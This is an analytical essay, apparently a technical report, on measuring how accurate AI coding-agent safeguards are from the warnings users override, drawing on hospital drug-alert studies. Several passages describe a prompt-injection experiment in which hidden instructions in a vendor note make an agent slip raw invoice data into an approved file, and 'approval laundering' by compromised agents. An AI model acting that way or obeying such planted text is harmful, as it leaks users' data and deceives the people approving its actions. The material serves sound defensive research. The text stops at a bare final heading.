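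In Claude Code, an agent allowed to retry a blocked action might take another route instead. If it does retry, the retry is a new call, so someone has to link it to the blocked one. If the user leaves auto mode to run the command, Claude Code logs the change of permission mode, but nothing in the log labels it as an override. It probably is one if the switch comes within a minute or two of the block and the same command runs next.

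### Users who have left the record

Some users have set Claude Code to skip warnings. An *allow rule* lets a certain type of command run without asking the user, who can write the rule in a settings file or create it by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. *Bypass mode* turns off nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts and safety checks. In both cases the actions run, and some may do harm, but the log contains no warning to link to the outcome.

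These users are not a fringe. Anthropic published figures for June 2026:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command outright, and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which amount to nearly the same thing because a Python script can do whatever a shell command can. The wording does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case almost half had let the agent run practically anything, or only of those with an allow rule, in which case about a quarter of all active users had.

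The 62% has a different limitation. It counts anyone who had ever taken either step, including people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a test command and still see most prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections off.

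When a user chooses "don't ask again" in an interactive session, Claude Code logs that choice once as the user's decision. It attributes every later command that matches the rule to "config", a label that also covers the current permission mode, company policy, permission granted earlier in the session, and inherently safe tools. The event does not show which of these applied. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a script and the agent then runs it 200 times, the log holds one user decision and 200 entries with the same label as routine file reads. If the 90th run deletes something, nobody can use the label to trace the deletion to the user's choice.

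Missing warnings can make a safeguard look more precise when it hasn't changed. Suppose a safeguard would flag 1,000 actions, 200 of them harmful, but users' allow rules let through 500 of the harmless ones and 20 of the harmful ones before the safeguard sees them. It then issues 480 warnings, 180 of them right, so its precision is 37.5% instead of 20%. The higher figure is correct for the warnings users received, but it would mislead a company that planned to apply the safeguard to everyone and ignore their allow rules.

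When careless users leave, they distort the harm rate among overrides instead. Suppose half of the 1,000 warnings go to the discerning users of the earlier example and half to the indiscriminate ones. Together they let 120 harmful and 720 harmless actions run, a harm rate of 14.3%. If the indiscriminate users all switch to bypass mode, only the discerning users' overrides remain in the log, and the rate drops to 7.7%. The safeguard's precision is still 20% and its remaining users behave as they did before, but the drop makes the warnings look less accurate.

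Anthropic's figures predate August 2026, when auto mode started to become the default, a change that has probably brought some actions back under review. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the broadest allow rules, such as those for any shell command or for Python, so the classifier reviews those commands. Narrower rules still apply, so a rule that allows a particular script can let through a destructive option the user never considered. The classifier doesn't review that command unless the user turns on a setting that sends it almost every shell command. People who had already chosen another default mode could keep it. Users of bypass mode accept a warning dialog once and don't get it in later sessions.

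A team can measure how much activity its warning data miss, even though it can't recover the warnings that these users never received. It needs to record the permission mode each session started in as well as any changes, because a session that stays in bypass mode throughout has no change to log. It also needs a copy of the allow rules in force. It can then report the number of actions that ran in sessions without warnings alongside the number of overrides. If a quarter of a team's sessions run entirely in bypass mode, its override data describe at most the other three quarters.

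## Labelling what happened after an override

When the log shows that an overridden action ran, a reviewer still has to judge whether it did harm, because block precision depends on that judgement. Reviewers can easily confuse this question with whether the warning was right about the risk or whether the user had good reason to override it. Most hospital studies have concentrated on the user's reasons, so their headline figures are not estimates of how often the alerts were right.

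### Three labels for one override

Suppose a safeguard warns that a forced push will overwrite colleagues' commits (saved changes) on a shared branch, and the user lets the push run anyway. The *risk label* records whether the danger was real, given the actual state of the branch. *Override appropriateness* records whether the user's decision was reasonable, given what they knew or could easily have checked. The *outcome label* records whether harm followed. All eight combinations of these three labels can occur.

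| Danger real? | Override reasonable? | Harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Every colleague says the branch is free, but one has forgotten a commit and loses it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The user copies the branch first and restores the commits afterwards |
| Yes | No | Yes | The user approves without reading, and a colleague loses a day's work |
| Yes | No | No | The user approves without reading, but the colleague has another copy |
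| No | Yes | Yes | The user knows it is their own scratch branch, but the push starts an automated job that crashes a test server |
| No | Yes | No | The user knows it is their own scratch branch, and nothing goes wrong |
| No | No | Yes | The user approves without checking which branch it is; it is a scratch branch, but the job crashes the server |
| No | No | No | The user approves without checking, and nothing goes wrong |

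The first row has close parallels in hospitals. In the high-dose alert study, Wong and colleagues describe a patient taking metoprolol, which lowers blood pressure. The patient's doctors had gradually raised the dose and had ordered nurses to withhold the drug if the pressure fell too low. Reviewers judged the override appropriate, but the patient's blood pressure dropped to 74/45 after a dose.

The server crashes show why it helps to record the kind of harm. The safeguard warned about lost commits, and none were lost. Hospital researchers usually count only the type of harm the alert warned about, which keeps unrelated events out of the figures. A team running an agent can keep two fields, one for the harm in the warning and one for any other harm. Block precision as defined here includes both kinds of harm, but a team checking whether a rule blocks actions for the right reason needs the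 first field.

A harmless outcome is weak evidence that a warning was wrong. Suppose a safeguard warns only about actions that each have a 10% chance of doing harm. Every warning identifies a real risk, but only about one action in ten would do harm, so block precision is 10%. A team that examined 20 overrides would find no harm about 12% of the time. If it concluded that the safeguard was always wrong, it might remove warnings that were all justified.

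The opposite mistake is to label an outcome harmful because the user took a reckless risk. That would push the measured harm rate towards the share of warnings that were justified, so it would no longer estimate block precision. A team should calculate block precision and the share of justified warnings separately.

### Whether the rule fired correctly and whether it mattered

"The warning was right" can mean that the software should have shown the warning or that the user should have followed it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 307 overridden alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh. Two clinical pharmacists judged that the software had displayed 246 of them (80%) appropriately and that physicians had appropriately overridden 244 (79%). For at least 183 alerts (about 60%), then, the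 alert was correct and the physician was also right to override it.

In that study, an alert counted as correct if it followed its own rule. All 40 egg-allergy alerts did, yet the pharmacists approved 38 of the 40 overrides. The same test would be almost useless for an agent's safeguard, because a rule against forced pushes would count as correct every time it stopped one, even on a scratch branch that nobody else uses.

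*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) used a more demanding test in a Seoul hospital's emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the records for 382 alerts and judged whether each alert suited the patient's condition. They also judged the treating physician's response, whether it was to heed the alert or override it.

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Could not decide |
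|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 28 alerts (7.3%) were relevant in Seoul, compared with the 80% that were correct in Riyadh. The Seoul software was not necessarily eleven times worse, because the studies sampled alerts differently. Park and colleagues chose 20 drug alerts that physicians often overrode, while Alsaidan and colleagues sampled similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug alerts made up 80% of the total. The difference in the test probably matters a great deal too. For an agent, the risk label should follow the Seoul approach and depend on the facts of the case, such as what was on the branch.

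### What the study of six intensive care units found

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital ran a broader prospective study in the same six intensive care units as the high-dose study. From July 2016 to April 2017 they collected alerts about doses, allergies, drug interactions, drugs unsuitable for older patients (geriatric alerts) and drugs that need care in patients with weak kidneys (renal alerts). Prescribers overrode 88.5% of 24,231 such alerts. The researchers selected subtypes that were frequent or potentially severe, and excluded patients who stayed in hospital less than 24 hours after the override. This left 2,448 overrides from 712 hospital stays.

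Two clinical pharmacists independently judged each override against criteria written in advance for each type of alert, and found 81.6% appropriate. For the 1,636 overrides after which patients received the drug, one reviewer summarised the relevant notes and test results. Two other reviewers, who did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate, decided whether an adverse drug event had occurred, how likely the drug was to have caused it and how severe it was. A physician settled disagreements. The reviewers identified 56 events.

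*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 hospital studies, including this one. The table shows this study's results for each type of alert beside the range of appropriateness across the review.

| Alert type | Overrides studied | Judged appropriate | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Range of appropriateness in the review |
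|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 277 | 83.4% | 11.5 | 0.6 | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 1,806 | 82.0% | 11.4 | 2.0 | 0–95% |
| Dose | 41 | 43.9% | 17.6 | 11.1 | 43.9–88.8% |
| Geriatric | 21 | 14.3% | 11.1 | 0 | 14.3–57% |
| Renal | 303 | 87.5% | 30.8 | 0 | 12–87.5% |

The study's main result was a rate of 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times higher when the override was inappropriate.

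Both headline rates are simple averages of the five rows in the table, so the 21 geriatric overrides count for as much as the 1,806 drug-interaction overrides. Inappropriate overrides have the higher rate in every row, so the direction of the finding doesn't depend on this averaging. For drug interactions, which make up three quarters of the sample, their rate is nearly six times that of appropriate overrides.

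The size of the effect is less certain than the published figures suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 4.63 to 7.71, so its upper limit is 1.7 times its lower limit. With only 56 events, the upper limit of an ordinary interval would be at least 2.8 times the lower limit, however the events were divided. The rates also count only drugs that patients received. For example, the study included 41 dose overrides, but the four events after them must be three among 17 drugs given and one among nine.

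The rate also depends on what counts as an event. The reviewers rated 52 of the 56 as only possibly caused by the drug. The rate is 3.4 per 100 drugs given if those count and 0.2 if they don't. Thirty-six events were heart tracings with too long a QTc, which is the time the heart's lower chambers take to activate electrically and recover within each beat, adjusted for heart rate. A long QTc raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, but it is a test result, and many patients would not have felt anything. The researchers acknowledge that other studies might not have counted such readings. An agent team must likewise decide whether to count an access token that an agent exposed but nobody is known to have used.

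### Why the study cannot measure the alerts' precision

Every override in the study, appropriate or not, followed an alert. The comparison therefore shows that pharmacists with the whole chart could tell the more dangerous overrides from the less dangerous ones, but not how well the alert software could. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the result confirms that alerts can identify clinically important situations.

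Prescribers heeded roughly 2,800 of the 24,231 alerts, and the study did not follow what happened to those patients. This gap is clearest for geriatric alerts. Prescribers overrode only 2.3% of them, and the pharmacists judged 18 of the 21 overrides inappropriate, which suggests that the alerts were often right. But the study's results would be the same whether every heeded geriatric alert had prevented an injury or none had.

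Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 extra days in intensive care. Harm from the drugs may explain some of the increase, but some patients may have been sicker than the adjustment captured, which could lead to both longer stays and riskier prescriptions. The researchers acknowledge that they can show only an association.

### What a high rate of appropriate overrides means

Across the 23 studies in the review, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% in a study of renal alerts to 100% for outpatient drug allergy alerts. The share also varied widely within each type of alert. Each research team wrote its own criteria, so some of the variation reflects the reviewers' standards.

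The renal alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital show that a rise in appropriateness can be misleading. Reviewers judged 27% of renal overrides appropriate from 2009 to 2011 and 87.5% in the later study. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its own software, whose alerts it had refined for years, with a commercial system. About half of the later renal overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium chloride, for which the old system had no active alerts, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. Prescribers had more alerts that were safe to ignore, so the rise may not mean that they had become more careful.

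An agent team could make the same mistake after tightening a safeguard. If the new version stops many harmless commands, users will have good reasons to override it, and override appropriateness will rise. It would also rise if the safeguard stayed the same and users got better at judging its warnings.

Appropriateness is still somewhat related to harm. Only five of the 23 studies compared adverse events after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more after inappropriate ones. However, Poly and colleagues had too little data to combine the results into an overall rate of harm. A team that has only appropriateness labels therefore can't derive outcome labels from them.

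### When the alert was right and the doctor will keep watch

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of drug-interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reason was "will monitor", as in the high-dose study. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs and promises to check the patient's blood is accepting that the alert may be right. Many of the reviewed studies called an override appropriate if the doctor gave this reason. If a team treated every appropriate override as a false alarm, it would count correct alerts as mistakes.

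The extra care also changes the outcome. If monitoring catches a rising drug level before it injures the patient, the record shows a drug given and no harm. The same override without precautions might have harmed the patient. Monitoring can also make an override look more harmful, because a patient who has more tests is more likely to have a mild problem noticed.

Doctors who override an alert don't always do what they say they will. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug-interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices near Boston. They selected the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and reviewed eight overrides by each. Among the appropriate overrides, 121 gave the reason "will monitor as recommended". The doctor ordered the right test within a set time, such as two weeks for digoxin or three days for methotrexate, in only 43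 of these cases (35.5%). Because the sample favors people who override often, the figure may be lower than for a typical doctor.

Slight and colleagues also show that criteria can treat the same reason differently depending on the drugs involved. They first classed certain drug combinations as too dangerous to prescribe together, and counted overrides for those combinations as inappropriate even when the prescriber promised to monitor the patient. Of the 218 overrides with "will monitor" as the reason, 97 failed this check.

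A coding agent's user might make a backup before allowing a forced push. Suppose users override the warning on 100 pushes, 30 of which would destroy needed work if there were no backup. If users made backups in half of those 30 cases, the log would record 15 losses, for a measured harm rate of 15%. But 30% of the pushes would have done harm if they had run as the agent proposed, without the backups.

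When an override causes no harm, the log should record whether the action was harmless anyway or a precaution prevented the harm. It should also record whether the user took the precaution before or after the warning appeared. A user who always makes backups would have avoided the loss without the safeguard, but a user who made one only after the warning was acting on it, even though the log counts the decision as an override.

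### A labelling procedure for agent actions

A team should write its criteria for each type of warning before anyone looks at the outcomes. For forced pushes, the team might call the danger real if the branch held another person's commits that existed nowhere else on the server. It might call an override reasonable if the user had checked for such commits or knew who used the branch. It might record harm if someone lost commits they needed or spent more than an hour recovering them. The team can test draft criteria on a small batch. Alsaidan and colleagues used 100 alerts to settle their criteria and decide how many more to review.

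Reviewers need different evidence for each label. To judge the risk, they need the state of the branch just before the push. To judge the user's decision, they need the warning, the conversation and anything else the user could see at the time. Neither set of evidence should include what happened afterwards, because a bad result makes a reasonable decision look careless. Reviewers who assess harm should see the later evidence but not the appropriateness label, as in the intensive care study. Reviewers also shouldn't know which version of the safeguard issued the warning, particularly if the team is comparing versions. The user who overrode the warning can explain what they knew but shouldn't label their own decision.

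A second reviewer should label the cases independently, and a third should settle disagreements. If there are too many cases to label twice, the second reviewer can label every case the first marked as harmful or uncertain, plus a random sample of the rest. Slight and colleagues had a physician repeat 80 of the pharmacist's 338 chart reviews.

The share of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5 of 100 overrides as harmful, but only two of those are the same cases. They agree on 94 of the 100, because both called 92 harmless. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

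κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The reviewers agree on most cases but on few of the harmful ones, which matter most for the estimate.

Published κ values for override appropriateness run from 0.79 to 0.97 in the review by Poly and colleagues, but in Seoul κ was 0.47 for the relevance of the alerts and 0.28 for the physicians' responses. The reviewers in Seoul had less information because the software did not ask physicians for their reasons. A team that gets values this low should rewrite its criteria and label the cases again, because reviewers can agree on a label through discussion without the label being reliable. It should also report what its κ measures agreement on. The intensive care researchers reported a κ of 0.89 with 92.1%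 agreement on appropriateness. With that much agreement on a yes-or-no label, κ can be at most about 0.84, so they were probably comparing finer categories, such as which criterion applied.

Severity needs its own label, because a harm rate treats a lost scratch file and a leaked customer database as equal. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 when it had a model grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged:

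| Score | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible action confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Production-level harm | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Company-wide, irreversible harm | Leaking a company's entire source code |

Anthropic used a second 0-to-10 scale to rate how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate harm that users had requested from harm that agents caused with less direction. Anthropic published no reference points for this scale, so a team needs to write its own. For example, 0 could mean that the user had ruled the action out, 5 that the request left it open, and 10 that the user had named both the action and its target.

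Overrides require two changes to how a team applies these scales. Reviewers should score explicitness from what the user asked for before the warning. Otherwise the override would count as an explicit request, and nearly every action in the sample would score high. They should also give two severity scores, one for the harm that occurred and one for the worst harm that was reasonably likely, so that the record shows when an action was dangerous but caused no harm.

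A model can do much of this grading, but people should independently label a random sample to check it. If the same model also powers the safeguard, the two may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Reviewers should also be able to answer "undecided". If reviewers find 5 harmful outcomes among 100 overrides and can't classify 10 others, the harm rate is between 5% and 15%. Counting the undecided cases as harmless would hide that uncertainty.

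### Three labelled actions

These invented cases all begin with a warning that the user overrides. To give scores between Anthropic's reference points, a team would have to add further reference points, such as 2 for the loss of up to a day's work by one person.

| | Discarded working copy | Script published outside the company | Production migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Get the tests passing from a clean start" | "Get this script to our contractor" | "Run the customer-table migration on production today" |
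| Warned action | Discard all uncommitted changes | Post the script on a public code-sharing site | Change the live database without a test run or backup |
| Danger real? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Override reasonable? | Yes, decided by a third reviewer | No | No |
| Harm? | Yes | Undecided | No |
| Severity: actual / possible | 2 / 2 | Undecided / 6 | 0 / 7 |
| Explicitness of request | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Precaution | None | Page removed after two hours | None |
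| Outcome window | Closed the next day | Open; last check on day 30 | Closed on day 35 |

In the first case, the agent is about to run `git reset --hard`, which discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files. The user looks at the list of four modified files, recognises them as files the agent has been editing, and approves. One of them also contained the user's own edits from the previous evening, which the user has to redo. One reviewer considers the override reasonable because the user checked the list. A second argues that the user should have looked at the changes themselves. The written criterion is only whether the user checked which files would be affected, so the third reviewer sides with the first. Whatever the reviewers decide about the user, the outcome is harmful and the warning counts towards block precision.

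The second case resembles the public posting that Anthropic says auto mode prevented. By default, Claude Code would treat much of this kind of sharing as a hard block, so the example assumes a safeguard that the user can override. The user wants to share a script with one contractor, checks it for passwords, finds none and approves posting it on a public page. The script names an internal server and describes how the company stores customer records. The override is inappropriate because company rules require permission to publish code, and the user did not ask for permission.

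Nobody is known to have used the information, but someone may have copied it in the two hours before the page was removed, so the outcome is uncertain. Reviewers could count any exposure of internal information as harm, as the intensive care researchers did with abnormal heart tracings, but they would have to adopt that rule before seeing the case and apply it to every other exposure. Without such a rule, the label stays undecided, and the team reports its harm rate both with and without this case counted as harm.

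Reviewers are most likely to get the third case wrong. A migration changes the structure of a database, and a faulty one can delete or corrupt records. The user explicitly asked the agent to run the migration on the live system, but did not ask it to skip the test run or the backup. The migration finishes in under a minute. Reviewers compare the number of records before and after, read the error logs, wait until the monthly billing run has used the new table, and find that everything works.

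The outcome label is "harmless", although the warning was justified and the override was not. If the reviewers change the outcome to "harmful" because the user was reckless, they inflate block precision. If they change the risk label to "no danger" because nothing broke, they lose the evidence that the safeguard had identified a real risk. If the user had responded to the warning by testing the migration on a copy and fixing a fault that would have deleted records, the override would have been reasonable and the outcome label would be "harmless because of a precaution".

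## Which warnings users override

Even with accurate labels, a team needs the selection ratio to calculate block precision from the harm rate among overrides, and it can't get that ratio from an ordinary log. Experimenters can measure it if they write the agent's actions themselves, because they then know which ones are dangerous, including those that users don't let through. Three such experiments on AI agents appeared in 2026, and their results imply selection ratios from about 0.3 to 0.9.

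### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

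The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also ran its auto mode classifier on the same commands and published the totals and the number of disagreements in each direction between tester and classifier. The counts for the cases where they agreed follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
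| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The selection ratio also requires the approval rate for harmless commands, which Anthropic did not publish for these testers. A rough substitute is the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in everyday Claude Code use, since nearly all of those prompts presumably concern harmless actions. The ratio is then 86.4% over 97%, or 0.89. If a team with such users finds that 5% of its overridden actions did harm, the odds of harm are 0.0526. Dividing by 0.89 gives 0.059, which is a block precision of about 5.6%. Using the uncorrected 5% would understate precision by about 0.6 percentage points, an error the team could accept.

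Strictly, the selection ratio concerns only actions the safeguard flags. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked (85.4%) and 110 of the 116 it allowed (94.8%), so they were somewhat better at spotting dangers the classifier also caught. Using the 85.4% rate lowers the ratio to 0.88, but the precision is still 5.6%.

People look more discerning when measured by refusals than by approvals. The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 4.5 times the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse. But overrides are approvals, and the approval rates, 86% and 97%, are close. Suppose users approve harmful and harmless actions at these rates. Out of 1,000 warnings with a precision of 20%, they would let 173 harmful and 776 harmless actions run. The harm rate among overrides would be 18.2%, close to the true 20%. Of the 51 warnings they heeded, 27 would concern harmful actions.

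Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the 97% holds throughout, the selection ratio rises from 0.86 to 0.98, so overrides become a better sample of the warnings as users get tired and let more harm through. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late refusal rates come from different people. Anthropic does not describe how the vendor placed the command, and unless the vendor chose its position at random, part of the decline could come from differences between testers who get through 50 prompts and those who don't.

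### Why 0.89 may not apply to warnings

Sampling error is a minor problem compared with doubts about what the two rates measure. With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 11.5% to 15.7%, so the ratio is between 0.87 and 0.91.

The 86.4% comes from testers with nothing of their own at stake, and the 97% from developers at work. If the testers approved 99% of harmless prompts, the ratio would be 0.87. If they approved only 80% because being evaluated made them wary, it would be 1.08, and the bias would be in the opposite direction. The ratio cannot fall below 0.864 if the testers' figure holds for developers, because no approval rate can exceed 100%. But developers might refuse more dangerous commands in a repository they care about, or fewer, because real harmful actions are often less obvious than the ones a researcher picks for a test.

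The planted command also appeared in an ordinary prompt that didn't mark it as suspicious. A warning gives users a reason to check more carefully, which probably lowers the approval rates for both harmful and harmless actions. If warned users approved half of the harmful actions and 80% of the harmless ones, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.63. If 5% of the actions they approved were harmful, the safeguard's precision would then be 7.8%.

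The relative difference between the two override rates is even larger in auto mode, because a blocked action stays blocked unless the user intervenes. When users habitually approve actions, both rates are near 100%, so their ratio must be close to 1, but when blocking is the default, both rates may be a few percent and the ratio can be much further from 1. For example, users who override 1% of warnings about harmful actions and 5% of warnings about harmless ones have a selection ratio of 0.2, even though the rates differ by only four percentage points.

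Users may also refuse harmless actions for reasons unrelated to danger, just as they may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or takes too long. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans. If they refused harmless warned actions at the same rate, only 61% of those actions would run, and the ratio could be as high as 1.64.

### Eighteen actions in one simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both approval rates in the same people. The participants were 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each received $10 and spent about 11 minutes supervising a scripted assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some evening planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the participant had set, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The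 other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request and included buying travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages. The prompts described every action in plain language.

Yan compared three arrangements. Participants in the first group approved or denied all 18 actions. For the second group, a model had sorted the actions in advance, so eight ran automatically and ten, including all seven overreaching ones, went to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote their own rules ("do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

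| | Participant decides everything | Model decides what to ask | Participant writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Required actions approved when asked | 94.1% | 88.6% | At most 100% |
| Selection ratio | 0.43 | 0.52 | At least 0.67 |

The 88.6% approval rate is calculated from Yan's figures. In the second group, 96.9% of required actions went ahead, but eight of the eleven never produced a prompt. The other three produced 132 prompts, and users refused 15 of them, leaving 88.6% approved. Dividing by 96.9% instead would give a ratio of 0.48, but the 96.9% includes actions that nobody had a chance to refuse.

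The second group most resembles users of a safeguard whose warnings can be overridden. Yan told these participants that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. Seven of the ten actions the model flagged were overreaching, so its block precision was 70% if overreach counts as harm. Participants approved 259 of the 440 prompts, and 142 of those approvals (54.8%) were for overreaching actions. A team that saw only the overrides would estimate the model's block precision at about 55%.

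The ratio of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.60 if every decision is independent. Each participant made ten decisions, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The definition of overreach affects the ratio more than sampling error does. An action counts as overreach if the user had not asked for it, and one of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Participants approved the call 88% of the time in the first group and 84% in the second, presumably because they didn't mind it. If the call counts as harmless, the ratios fall to 0.35 and 0.45. The $12 insurance, which half of the second group approved, is a similar case, because it is hard to say that the assistant harmed someone who read "add travel insurance" and agreed to it.

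The third group approved each of the seven overreaching actions more often than either of the other groups did. Part of the reason may be that some participants' settings kept them from being asked. Ten of the 35 had chosen "never" for private information, so they never saw a prompt asking to read their messages, and the remaining participants were probably more relaxed about it. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if every action that a "never" rule stopped counts as a refusal, 148 of 245 overreaching actions ran (60.4%), against 46.1% in the second group. Yan says the study cannot identify why. Users' own settings also affect which cases appear in override data, because a "never" rule works like a hard block for that user and removes the cases the user would have been most likely to refuse.

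Participants' approvals at prompts also often conflicted with what they had said they wanted. Before the task, they answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to such a question, later chose "ask me first" as the rule, and then faced the prompt. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the particular case, but a reviewer who treats every approval as a considered judgement that the action was fine would be reading too much into it.

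### What the prompt lets users see

People can only tell harmful actions from harmless ones if they can see some difference between them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of the permission prompt matters. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoice rows.

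In one experiment, 80 volunteers each saw one of four prompt designs and judged 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious. The simplest prompt briefly described the action. The second added the exact tool arguments, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

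Each design produced 120 malicious and 120 benign decisions, so the selection ratio is the number of malicious approvals divided by the number of benign approvals. The last column applies each ratio to a safeguard with 20% precision.

| Prompt design | Malicious approved | Benign approved | Selection ratio | Harm rate among overrides at 20% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 0.60 | 13.0% |
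| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 0.48 | 10.7% |
| Instructions and full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 0.37 | 8.5% |
| Linked steps and combined effect | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 0.28 | 6.6% |

Better prompts prevented more harm but made the overrides a worse sample for estimating how often the safeguard is right. Moving from the first design to the fourth would halve the harm rate among overrides without any change in the safeguard. The gap between the third and fourth designs is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth had 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 to 39 seconds with the two fullest designs.

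Real approval prompts often resemble the poorer designs. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In one example, a user had asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a one-line shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched the result. It did not show the user's request or the one-word change that would result. The user could also choose not to be asked again about that type of edit.

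The three experiments give very different corrections for the same observation, so a team can't substitute any single published ratio for its own. If 5% of overridden actions did harm, block precision is about 5.6% for Anthropic's testers, 9.2% for Yan's second group and 15.7% for volunteers with the fullest prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

How often dangerous actions came up may explain some of the spread in approval rates. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the proposals were dangerous, and approval of those was 24% to 55%. In Yan's, seven of 18 were dangerous, and approval was 40% to 67%. In Anthropic's, there was one dangerous prompt per session, and approval was 86%. Approval was higher where dangerous actions were rarer, but this pattern is only suggestive because the studies also differ in their participants, prompts and kinds of action. Hossain and colleagues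 expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how common they are.

If people grow careless with routine prompts because few of them involve real danger, they should take more care with warnings, which are fewer and more often concern real dangers. In the Codex snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues described, a person approving manually would have seen 720 requests, while someone shown only the reviewer's denials would have seen three. A person who sees only three denials has little chance to develop a habit of dismissing them. This suggests that the selection ratio is lower for warnings than for prompts, and the bias therefore larger, but nobody has tested this on a deployed agent.

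### When harmful actions look like ordinary work

None of the three experiments gives clear evidence of a selection ratio above 1, but they show how one could arise for particular kinds of action. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Others, like the invoice file, depended on earlier steps. With the full log, volunteers approved 10 of 40 visible violations (25%) and 29 of 80 that depended on earlier steps (36%). For violations that involved a dependency across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with the linked prompt and the same number with the log.

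An average override rate over all harmful actions hides how much the rate varies among them. A safeguard that tracks where data came from, like the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues, will often warn about actions that look innocent to a person. If the prompt doesn't explain how the action is connected to the data's source, users have reason to think the safeguard is mistaken and override it. They would then be more likely to approve the harmful actions it catches than those caught by a simple rule against, say, deleting a home directory.

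Experimenters also fix planted actions in advance, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting an action until people approve it. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier findings that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. They also cite work on approval laundering, in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. In that case the user may have judged the action on the screen sensibly, and the override is no evidence of how they would have judged the action that did the damage.

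### Prescribers and the alerts they dismiss

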